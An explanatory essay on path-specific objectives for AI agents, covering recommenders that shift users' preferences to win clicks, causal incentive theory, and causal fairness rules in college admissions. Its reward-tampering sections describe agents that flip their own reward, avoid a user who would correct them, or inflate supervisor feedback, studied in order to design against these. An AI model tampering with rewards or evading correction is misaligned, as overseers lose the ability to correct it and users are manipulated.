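# Do path-specific constraints on AI agents force Pareto-dominated behaviour?

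## What is a path-specific constraint, and what is Pareto dominance?

A path-specific constraint on an AI agent is a rule about which causal routes from action to reward the agent may use. The usual example is a recommender system, which picks the posts or articles a user sees, trained to collect clicks. The recommender can get clicks by finding things the user already likes or by turning the user into someone who clicks more readily, and the designer does not want clicks won the second way to count. But forbidding a route may rule out options that would have been better for everyone concerned, leaving the agent with a choice that economists call Pareto dominated.

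Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move users towards those preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call the user's preferences in this situation *delicate state*, meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political opinions are an example, since few designers would want to specify which ones a news app should reward.

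In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised a composite measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These are effects of the feed as a whole, so they don't show how much of the extra engagement came from changed attitudes and how much from better-chosen posts. Nor do they show that the algorithm shifted opinion in order to get clicks. A designer who wants to credit the algorithm only for engagement from better-chosen posts first needs to define how to separate the two effects.

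### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. The direction matters because intervening on a variable affects the variables downstream of it but not those upstream, as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains. A *structural model* adds an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and usually some random noise.

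The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. To *intervene* on the flame is to replace its equation with a fixed value, as if someone had poured kerosene into the grill and lit it with a match. If the knob is on high and the intervention sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high. The usual notation for this intervention is do(Flame = low).

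The recommender needs three variables. Let $A$ be its action, with 0 for a mixed feed and 1 for a feed of nothing but politics. Let $Z$ be the user's taste for politics on a scale from 0 to 1, and $Y$ the number of clicks per day. Arrows run from $A$ to $Z$, from $Z$ to $Y$, and from $A$ straight to $Y$. With invented numbers and no noise, the equations are:

$$Z = 0.2 + 0.6A$$

$$Y = 10 - 5A + 20AZ$$

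The mixed feed gets 10 clicks whatever the user's taste. The politics feed gets $5 + 20Z$ clicks, which is low unless the user cares about politics. But the politics feed also raises $Z$, the user's interest in politics, from 0.2 to 0.8, so it gets 21 clicks. The *total effect* of choosing politics over the mixed feed is 21 − 10 = 11 clicks.

### Cutting the path through the user's taste

To remove the route through $Z$, pick a *default action*, here the mixed feed, and work out what the user's taste would have been under it. That value is 0.2. Then compute the clicks with the politics feed in place but with the taste still at 0.2:

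$$10 - 5 + 20 \times 0.2 = 9$$

The politics feed gets eleven more clicks in total than the mixed feed's 10, but one fewer when we exclude the gain from changing the user. This effect of −1 is a *path-specific effect*, the part of one variable's effect on another that travels along chosen paths, with the other paths held at their default values.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, originally from 2001) gives the general definition. In an older standard example, a contraceptive pill may promote thrombosis directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. A doctor may reasonably want to know the direct effect alone. With one intermediate variable, holding that variable at its default value is enough. This fails in longer graphs, because the same variable can lie both on a path that should stay open and on one that should not. Pearl's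 method therefore sets the inputs to each equation separately. An input that arrives along an open arrow takes its new value, and an input along a closed arrow takes the value it would have had under the default.

We use a default instead of fixing the user's taste at some number because the result would depend on the number chosen. With $Z$ fixed at 0.5, the politics feed would get 15 clicks, 5 more than the mixed feed. Weinberger argues in *Path-Specific Effects* that when the action and the intermediate variable interact, there is no single fact about how the action works "directly" regardless of that variable's value. We can ask only what a particular change of action would do if its effect travelled along the direct path alone, and to answer that we must specify which action we are changing from. The default is therefore part of the definition, and a different default can give a different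 effect.

Path-specific effects also need not add up to the total effect. They do in a linear model such as Weinberger's, where $M = aX$ and $Y = bM + cX$, so the direct effect is $c$, the indirect effect is $ab$, and the total is their sum. But the recommender's equations contain the product $AZ$, so its effects don't add up this way. If the feed stays mixed and only the user's taste moves to 0.8, clicks stay at 10, so the effect through taste alone is zero. The direct effect is −1, yet the total effect is 11. The missing 12 clicks come from the combination of a politics feed and a user who now likes politics. Pearl's general identity accounts for them through the reverse transition, in which the feed stays on politics, the user's taste returns from 0.8 to 0.2, and clicks fall by 12. A designer who scores the recommender with taste held at its default leaves out all 12, including any that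 could be credited to a good match between feed and user under a more generous accounting.

Effects of this kind are harder to measure than to calculate from an invented model. Pearl notes that standard experiments do not in general measure them, because that would require observing the same people both with and without the treatment. Gauthier and colleagues randomised feeds, which let them estimate total effects. Separating those effects by path requires further assumptions about the causal model.

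### Three ways to forbid a path

Suppose the recommender has one more option, a local news feed. It suits this user well, getting $12 + 5Z$ clicks, and as a side effect it raises the user's taste for politics to 0.4.

| Feed | User's taste for politics afterwards | Clicks | Clicks with taste held at its default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (default) | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Politics | 0.8 | 21 | 9 |
| Local news | 0.4 | 14 | 13 |

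A recommender that only maximises clicks picks politics. The designer could *ban the action*. The recommender would then pick local news, which may be what the designer wanted. But the designer has to foresee every action worth banning. A ban on politics wouldn't rule out a celebrity gossip feed that influenced the user in the same way.

The designer could instead impose a *no-change constraint*, which requires the delicate state to have exactly the same distribution as it would under the default action. The designer then doesn't need a list of bad feeds. In the example, this constraint allows only the mixed feed, because local news also shifts the user a little. Carroll and colleagues use a similar but softer method, which penalises departures from "safe" shifts, such as the way preferences would drift under a recommender that shows random items. They accept that any list of safe shifts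 will probably be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless policies along with the harmful ones.

Or the designer could *stop crediting reward that arrives through the delicate state*. This is called a *path-specific objective*. The recommender may choose any feed, but it is scored by the last column of the table, so it picks local news, which scores 13. The score gives no credit for changing the user's taste but doesn't penalise it either, so the taste still moves to 0.4. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, say that penalties on influence "try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence". For example, an agent that loses reward whenever the user's preferences depart from a baseline has a reason, which a path-specific objective would not give it, to stop the user from developing new interests, even ones that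 would have arisen without its help.

Action bans and no-change constraints both shrink the set of policies the agent may use. A *policy* here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of what the agent observes. The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines by adding cost functions $C_i$ and limits $d_i$ to an ordinary decision problem. The allowed set is

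$$\Pi_C = \{\pi \in \Pi : J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \text{ for all } i\}$$

where $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$, and the agent maximises reward within that set. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the same structure with long-run average costs. An action ban fits at once: charge a cost of 1 each time the agent takes the banned action, and set the limit to 0. A no-change constraint removes policies too, by fixing the probability of each value of the delicate state.

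A path-specific objective removes no policies from $\Pi$. The politics feed remains available, but the agent lacks a motive to choose it. Calling this a "constraint" is loose and could mislead, because a theorem about shrinking the set of policies does not automatically apply to an agent that has the whole set and a different score.

### Pareto dominance and what it is relative to

Judging whether any of these devices leads to bad behaviour requires a standard for comparing policies. Each stakeholder $i$ has a utility $u_i(\pi)$ for each policy $\pi$. A policy $\pi$ is *Pareto dominated* when some feasible alternative $\pi'$ has $u_i(\pi') \ge u_i(\pi)$ for every stakeholder, with strict inequality for at least one. It is *strongly Pareto dominated* when some feasible alternative is strictly better for every stakeholder. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible policies that are not Pareto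 dominated. Much of the standard's appeal is that we can reject a dominated policy without deciding whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss.

It does need a list of people. Consider two feeds and three parties, with scores that one may compare along a row but not between rows:

| Stakeholder | Mixed feed | Politics feed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 10 | 21 |
| Advertiser | 3 | 6 |
| User | 8 | 5 |

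If only the platform and the advertiser count, the politics feed strongly dominates the mixed feed. If the user also counts, scored here by the tastes they started with, neither feed dominates the other. Adding a stakeholder can never create strong dominance. It can create ordinary dominance, but only between policies that all the earlier stakeholders were indifferent between. So it is easier for a critic to show that a constraint leads to dominated policies if the list of stakeholders is short and their preferences are similar.

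Stakeholders can be hypothetical. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives a college admissions example in which the utility function adds an applicant's chance of graduating to a bonus $\lambda$ for belonging to an under-represented group. Each value of $\lambda$ from zero upwards represents someone with a different view of how much diversity is worth. If all of them would reject a policy, that is a stronger objection to it than one admissions officer's dislike.

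Whether a policy is dominated depends just as much on which alternatives are available. Suppose local news is available again and gives the platform 14, the advertiser 4 and the user 9. It then strongly dominates the mixed feed with all three stakeholders counted, though the mixed feed was on the frontier when there were only two feeds. Randomizing between policies can also add alternatives. If one policy gives two stakeholders 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10, choosing by a fair coin toss gives each an expected 5, which dominates a policy worth 4 to both.

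A fair test of a constraint therefore compares the agent's behaviour with everything it could have done without the constraint. Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise compare constrained policies with unconstrained ones. Comparing only permitted options would be uninformative here, because the mixed feed is the only feed the no-change constraint permits, so no permitted feed could dominate it. Even passing the fair test is only weak evidence that a feed is a good choice. The politics feed is on the frontier too, since no other feed gives the platform 21.

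### The question

In the toy example, the no-change constraint leads to a dominated policy in some cases but not in others. When the mixed and politics feeds are the only options and all three stakeholders are counted, the constrained recommender ends up on the Pareto frontier. Once local news is available, the same recommender is stuck with a feed that everyone likes less than local news.

It is harder to establish that path-specific constraints usually force dominated behaviour, because that requires some notion of a typical decision problem. Nilforoshan and colleagues supply one for fairness rules. They prove that causal fairness constraints "almost always" produce strongly dominated policies, in the measure-theoretic sense that the exceptions form a negligible set. Their constraints shrink the set of decision rules, as a no-change constraint shrinks the set of an agent's policies, so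 one can ask whether the exceptions are also negligible for no-change constraints. A path-specific objective leaves the agent free to choose any policy, so the question has to take another form. In the example, the recommender with that objective chose local news, which no other feed dominates. It would choose a dominated policy only if the score with one path left out ranked some option above another that every stakeholder prefers to it.

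## How does an objective leave out one causal path?

For the one-step recommender, a single substitution was enough to leave out the path through the user. An agent that acts over many steps is harder to score because its action can change the user, whose changed behaviour then affects later rewards and may change the user again. Farquhar and colleagues give a general construction for this case.

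### Building the objective

The designer first splits the state of the world at each time step $t$ into a robust part $S_t$ and a delicate part $Z_t$. A delicate part is *subtle* (hard to write a reward for) and *manipulable* (easy to harm on purpose). A reward can be hard to write because the designer is reluctant to rank the outcomes, as with political opinions. It can also be hard to write when the designer knows exactly which outcome they want, such as a particular share price, because an agent built to bring that price about could be guilty of market manipulation. If $Z$ is the code that computes the agent's reward, a penalty for altering the code is little use, because the altered code might not impose it.

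A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes a recommender simple enough to score by hand. It queues five posts, with a link at the bottom of each to the next, and earns a point per click. A user who doesn't click leaves the site. The user clicks a link about cats with probability 0.5 and a link about pandas with probability 0.4, but anyone who reads one panda post clicks every panda link that follows. $S$ records whether the user is still on the site, and $Z$ is their taste for pandas.

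The construction then goes as follows.

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$, here a queue of five cat posts, and a policy $\pi$ for any decisions the agent will make later. (The recommender chooses its whole queue at once, so it has no later decisions.)
2. Work out the values that $Z$ would take at every later step if the agent took $\bar a$. Call these $Z_{\bar a}$. Cat posts leave the taste for pandas where it was.
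3. For each candidate action $a$, work out what would happen if the agent took $a$, but use $Z_{\bar a}$ in place of the real $Z$ wherever it appears in an equation.
4. Add up the rewards, average over chance, and pick the action with the highest total.

A queue of panda posts gets $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ clicks on average, since a user who clicks any of the five posts clicks all of them. A queue of cats gets $0.5 + 0.5^2 + \dots + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$. Under the path-specific objective, which holds the taste for pandas at its default, the panda queue scores only $0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66$. So an agent with this objective queues cats, while an ordinary agent queues pandas.

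In symbols, the path-specific objective is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the random noise, $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $G'$ is the causal graph without the forbidden arrows, and $SE_{G'}$ is Pearl's path-specific effect of taking $a$ instead of $\bar a$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, this equals

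$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon)$$

which is the total reward when the agent takes $a$, follows $\pi$ afterwards, and $Z$ has its default values. The constant is the reward under the default action. For the panda queue the effect is $0.66 - 0.97 = -0.31$ and the score is 0.66, and since the same 0.97 comes off every action's score, both versions rank the actions identically.

### Why the incentive disappears

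A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with labels for the agent's decisions and for the rewards it maximises. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to higher reward. Let $D$ be the decision and $X$ the variable. Write $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ for the total reward when everything runs as usual except that $X$ takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen $d$. The agent has the incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some alternative $d$ with

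$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid pa^D]$$

where $pa^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides.

If the recommender that chose between mixed, politics and local news feeds simply maximises clicks, it shows politics and gets 21 clicks. If the user saw the politics feed but had the taste they would have developed under the mixed feed, it would get only 9. Because 9 differs from 21, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's taste.

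Everitt and colleagues also prove that, in a problem with one decision $D$, such an incentive over $X$ is possible if and only if the diagram has a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a reward. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from $X$ to a reward, then changing $X$ doesn't affect the reward. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. To show that a path makes an incentive possible, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, builds a case in which every variable along the path copies the one before it. The agent gets 1 for choosing 1 and would lose it if $X$ took the value it would have if the agent had chosen 0. The diagram alone can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one exists.

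Both halves of the path are necessary. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticises an older definition based on what an agent would gain if it could set $X$ at will. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive over $Z$ by deleting the arrows from the agent's actions to later values of $Z$, and from $S$ to later values of $Z$, in the graph they use for scoring. Deleting only the arrows from the actions would leave an indirect path through $S$. In the panda example, the user's taste changes because the user clicked and read a post, and clicking belongs to $S$. With both sets of arrows deleted, no path leads from the action to $Z$, so by the theorem the agent has no instrumental control incentive over it. The arrows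 out of $Z$ stay, so the score still depends on what the user likes, but not on the agent's effect on it.

As with the local news feed, $Z$ can still change as a side effect, and every optimal policy might push it in the same direction without using that change as a means to anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction for intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. According to that paper, intention and instrumental control incentives share the same graphical test, so deleting the arrows also rules out an intention to change $Z$.

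### Choosing the default

There are three ways to get the stand-in values for $Z$. A *policy baseline* simulates how $Z$ would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulator of the whole system. A *state baseline* applies a rule for how $Z$ tends to change by itself, without simulating a policy. A *fixed state* keeps $Z$ at its current value, which is reasonable if little would have changed anyway.

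The choice can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose the recommender has only the mixed and politics feeds, and an election campaign is about to raise the user's taste for politics from 0.2 to 0.3 whatever they see. Suppose also that the taste of earlier users rose by 0.02 over a similar period with no election. With the click equations from before, the scores are:

| Stand-in for the user's taste | Value | Politics feed | Mixed feed |
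|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | 0.2 | 9 | 10 |
| State baseline (earlier users' drift) | 0.22 | 9.4 | 10 |
| Policy baseline (mixed feed during the campaign) | 0.3 | 11 | 10 |

Only the policy baseline credits the politics feed for meeting an interest the user was going to develop anyway. But if the simulator overestimates the campaign's effect, the agent will show politics to someone who would have preferred the mixed feed.

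Farquhar and colleagues add two restrictions on the stand-in value. It must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action, because that would restore a path from the action to $Z$. It should also not depend on the policy the agent is learning, because the usual proofs that learning converges would no longer apply. If the designer instead uses the values of $Z$ that the agent's behaviour produces, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the politics feed raises the user's taste to 0.9 during the campaign and scores 23.

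### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long route, which earns a reward of 1, or a short route, which earns 10. Completing either route ends the task, but a person is standing on the short one, and the agent can't get through until they move. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself. The person's position is the delicate state.

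An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, which gets it 10. Farquhar and colleagues also compute a second return to judge the agents by what the designer cares about. This return subtracts 11 for barging, a penalty the agent never receives, so the ordinary agent scores −1.

The path-specific agent scores its options using a fixed state, as if the person will stay on the path. The short way is worth 0 and the long way 1, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1 under either scoring.

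| Agent | Reward as written | With the harm charged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, acts at random 10% of the time | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row has no reason to push the person into the river, but it sometimes barges by accident. Its next decision then responds to where the person is. The fixed value is now "river", so the short way scores 10 and the agent takes it. This is also the better choice when the harm is counted, since $-11 + 10$ beats $-11 + 1$. The agent's two averages differ by 0.53, and each push accounts for 11, so it barges in about one run in twenty.

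The agent also has very little reason to leave the person alone. With the person's position fixed at "path", barging first and then going the long way scores $0 + 1$, the same as going the long way at once. The payoffs don't penalise delay, so only a tie-break favours going the long way at once, and a slight change to the payoffs can make barging score higher.

### Why experiments cannot supply the score

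Designers can estimate path-specific effects over a single time step from experiments, given the usual assumptions about noise. Over several steps they generally can't, because the calculation requires one variable to have two values at once. In the panda example, the user's first click affects reward by a permitted route, through whether they see the later links, and by a forbidden one, through their taste for pandas. The score depends on what that click would be with a panda queue for the permitted route and with a cat queue for the forbidden one, but no user ever goes through both queues.

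Statisticians call such a variable a *recanting witness*. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) defines it as a variable that the action reaches by an open route and that leads to the outcome by both an open and a closed route. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that in a causal graph without hidden variables, the data determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains this result in detail.

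A small invented case shows why more data doesn't help. There are two feeds, A and B, and half of all users come back the next day whichever one they saw. Coming back changes a user's taste. A user who comes back with a changed taste is worth 10 clicks and everyone else is worth none, so both feeds earn 5 on average. Now consider two hypotheses:

- The same users come back after either feed.
- The users who come back after A are exactly those who would have stayed away after B.

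An experiment that shows each user one feed gives the same results under both hypotheses. But suppose we score feed B with A as the default, and block the causal path by which coming back affects taste. A user then counts for 10 clicks only if they come back after B and would also have come back after A, because we compute their taste as if they had seen A. Half of the users qualify under the first hypothesis, so B scores 5, but none qualify under the second, so it scores 0. If we instead assume that coming back after A is independent of coming back after B, the score is $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. That assumption fits the data no better than either hypothesis.

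Farquhar and colleagues accept this and compute the objective in simulation, where the designer can build such an independence assumption into the environment. Unlike an experiment, a simulator can also run the default and the candidate action on the same user with the same random draws. Outside a simulator, *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) uses independence across counterfactual worlds to estimate a narrower effect that leaves out every route through the witness. For a recommender, that would mean giving no credit for keeping users on the site. Carey points instead to Carroll and colleagues' method of inferring a user's hidden tastes from gradual shifts in behaviour, which requires its own assumptions.

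Estimates can go wrong even with a single decision. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a mobile game that picks opponents for new players. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces and also learns a little about using one. The designer treats the overrating as delicate and scores each match as if the player still held their original opinion of maces. But the two changes always happen together in the data, so a model that attributes later purchases to skill with the mace fits just as well as one that attributes them to the overrating. A matching algorithm that relies on the skill model will keep promoting maces. Armstrong and Gorman expect this kind of failure whenever the delicate variable shares information with one that the designer did not treat as delicate.

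### Earlier methods with the same structure

Several older safety proposals are path-specific objectives with a particular choice of $Z$ and default. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggested a *frozen preference model* for recommenders, in which the reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The default here is a fixed state. The approach works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. Carey's later version scores the clicks a user would give after seeing "inert posts" that leave preferences unchanged.

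The delicate state can also be the reward function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that should collect diamonds in a grid of tiles, but whose reward function mistakenly gives reward for rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that flip the rewards. An ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything.

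In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent evaluates future states by the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it maximises $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta$ is the parameters of the reward function. This holds $Z$ fixed in the rewards but not necessarily elsewhere. An agent that accounts for how a new reward function would change its later actions will avoid the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its later actions will follow the current function has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds. The general construction matches the second agent because it puts the default values into every equation that contains $Z$, including those for later actions.

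*Counterfactual reward* uses a policy baseline. The agent maximises the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. In the grid, the agent can predict that the user would have asked for diamonds, so it collects them. However, Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may disregard a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

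*Decoupled approval* is a way to train an agent that can tamper with its supervisor's feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its current policy. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for helping and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to all feedback. If the agent learns from feedback on the action it took, it gets 10 for pressing and 1 for helping. If it instead draws the two actions separately and presses half of the time, the button adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action. Feedback then averages $1 + 5 = 6$ for helping and $0 + 5 = 5$ for pressing, so the agent learns to help.

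This works because the button raises the answers to all questions equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't have this uniform effect. The method would fail if the button raised only the score for pressing it.

Decoupled approval also takes its default from the agent's own current policy, against Farquhar and colleagues' general advice. The earliest version of the idea, in Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), does the same. Taylor credits Chris Olah with the original suggestion, and counts a policy as optimal if it gets the highest score when that same policy supplies the default. A comment under the post shows that a path-specific score can be higher than any reward the agent could actually get. In its example, an agent picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the choice and copies it, and the agent earns 1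 only if the two differ, so it always earns 0. But if the agent tosses a fair coin and the objective leaves out its effect on the opponent, its score is 0.5.

A more recent, related method limits how far ahead the agent optimises. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each action, and uses the same graphical test to prove that the agent has no control incentive over states after the current step.

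### The stability assumption

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to have bad side effects on it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut even if someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people think for themselves despite influences from many directions. The experiment on X, in which a change of feed shifted users' political views, gives some reason to doubt this.

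Suppose that the posts a user finds most interesting, given their present views, would also radicalise them. A recommender that scores posts with the user's views held at their default will still put those posts first, because they are interesting. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, even random recommendations made preferences drift. One bad case can show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, and Carey describes the question as open for all the usual examples, including user preferences. A no-change constraint doesn't need to assume stability, because it would forbid the radicalising posts regardless of why the recommender would show them.

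## Why are causally fair decision rules almost always Pareto dominated?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed rules similar in form to a no-change constraint. One such rule requires a college to treat an applicant, on average, as it would have if the applicant had belonged to another racial group. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that such rules almost always lead to dominated decisions. Their proof depends on what the college knows and on how far the stakeholders agree.

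### Fairness rules for a college

In the example, a college sees only each applicant's test score $T$ and race, now written $A$. Group $a_1$ is under-represented in higher education and group $a_0$ is not. A decision rule $d(x)$ gives the probability of admission for an applicant with characteristics $x = (A, T)$, and $D$ equals 1 for those who get in. The college has room for a share $b$ of its applicants, so $\mathbb{E}[D] \le b$. Let $Y(1)$ be 1 if an applicant would graduate after getting in, and $Y(0)$ be 1 if they would graduate from another college after a rejection.

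Race affects an applicant's educational opportunities $E$, which affect academic preparation $M$. The test score depends on both $E$ and $M$, while the chance of graduating depends on $M$.

*Counterfactual equalized odds* requires

$$D \perp A \mid Y(1)$$

where $\perp$ means that two variables are independent. Among applicants who would graduate, the college must admit the same share of each group, and it must do the same among those who would not. *Conditional principal fairness* is a finer version, which compares applicants who also have the same $Y(0)$ and perhaps some other traits in common.

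*Counterfactual fairness*, from the paper *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), compares each applicant with the same person in another group:

$$\mathbb{E}[D(a') \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[D \mid X]$$

Here $D(a')$ is the decision the applicant would have received if their race had been $a'$ and everything downstream of race had changed accordingly. *Path-specific fairness* lets the change travel only along a chosen set of paths $\Pi$:

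$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\Pi,A,a'} \mid W] = \mathbb{E}[D \mid W]$$

where $W$ is all or part of what the college observes. For example, a committee may accept that race affects admissions through preparation but object to an effect through access to test coaching. It would then choose the path $A \to E \to T \to D$. To check the rule, it recomputes each score with the educational opportunities of the other group and the applicant's actual preparation, as in Pearl's method.

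All of this assumes that "changing an applicant's race" has a clear meaning. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and note that researchers can sometimes study a change in perceived race instead, for instance by changing the name on a job application.

### Why efficient rules are cut-offs

The stakeholders are people with views about admissions policy who differ, as before, only in their diversity bonus $\lambda \ge 0$. Each values an applicant at

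$$u(x) = \Pr(Y(1) = 1 \mid X = x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[A = a_1]$$

People with different values of $\lambda$ can disagree about applicants from different groups. Someone with $\lambda = 0.1$ prefers an $a_0$ applicant with a 0.8 chance of graduating to an $a_1$ applicant with a 0.5 chance, and someone with $\lambda = 0.5$ prefers the reverse. But each person gives every $a_1$ applicant the same bonus, so they all rank the applicants within a group identically.

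Nilforoshan and colleagues call a set of utilities *consistent modulo group* if all stakeholders agree on the sign of $u(x)$ and on how to rank applicants within each group. The sign of $u(x)$ indicates whether admitting an applicant is better than leaving the place empty.

Suppose now that the college admits an applicant with a 0.5 chance of graduating and rejects one from the same group with a 0.8 chance. Swapping the two raises every stakeholder's utility by 0.3, whatever their $\lambda$, and uses no extra places. So an efficient rule can never pass over a stronger applicant for a weaker one from the same group. It must have a cut-off $t_a$ for each group:

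$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(x) > t_a \\ 0 & \text{if } u(x) < t_a \end{cases}$$

Some pairs of cut-offs are inefficient. If the college requires a higher chance of graduating for applicants from $a_1$ than for those from $a_0$, it can move places to $a_1$ and gain both graduates and diversity. It should also fill every place as long as someone worth admitting remains. The remaining rules form a curve, from the one that maximises graduates to ones that admit more and more applicants from $a_1$.

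### A simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 applicants, a third of them in $a_1$, to a college with room for half. Educational opportunities average 1 in $a_0$ and 0 in $a_1$, preparation equals opportunities plus noise, and test scores follow

$$T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U_T$$

where $U_T$ is standard normal noise. These equations imply average scores of 60 in $a_0$ and 51 in $a_1$. For each definition of fairness, they use linear programming to find the best rule that satisfies it for a stakeholder with $\lambda = 1/4$.

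All the resulting rules are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that for each one, some other feasible rule gives the college both more graduates and more students from $a_1$. Under counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the best the college can do is admit every applicant with probability 1/2, regardless of score. If it instead admits the top half of each group by score, $a_1$ still gets about 16,700 of the 50,000 places, but more students graduate. The college can then give a few more places to $a_1$ and still have more graduates than under random admission.

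The applicants are invented, but a simpler rule has a similar effect in real data. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, used data from Broward County, Florida, to study COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict reoffending. The score ignores gender, which is a much weaker requirement than removing every causal effect of gender. Among people with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended but more than 60% of men did. A court that took gender into account could therefore detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety.

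### Too many conditions for two cut-offs

Theorem 1 generalises the simulation. It assumes that utilities are consistent modulo group, that each group can contain applicants worth admitting, and that utility has a density, so no sizeable block of applicants has exactly the same value. For almost every distribution of applicants and outcomes that meets these conditions, *any* rule satisfying counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. The same holds for conditional principal fairness if $W$ takes finitely many values and each can occur in every group. It also holds for path-specific fairness if $W$ takes finitely many values, at least two of which can occur in every group, and the utilities an applicant would have in the different groups have a joint density.

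A hypothetical example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the college has room for half of all applicants. In $a_0$, chances of graduating are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In $a_1$, low chances are more common, with density $2(1-r)$ at chance $r$. An efficient college chooses only two numbers, a cut-off for each group. If it must admit exactly half of the applicants, one cut-off determines the other. Requiring it to admit equal shares of would-be graduates from each group then fixes both, at about 0.48 for $a_0$ and 0.31 for $a_1$.

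| | Group $a_0$ | Group $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off (chance of graduating) | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Share admitted of those who would graduate | 77% | 77% |
| Share admitted of those who would not | 27% | 33% |

Counterfactual equalized odds also requires the last row to match, and the college has nothing left to adjust. It has to leave places empty or reject some applicants in favour of weaker ones from the same group. In either case, everyone would prefer a different rule.

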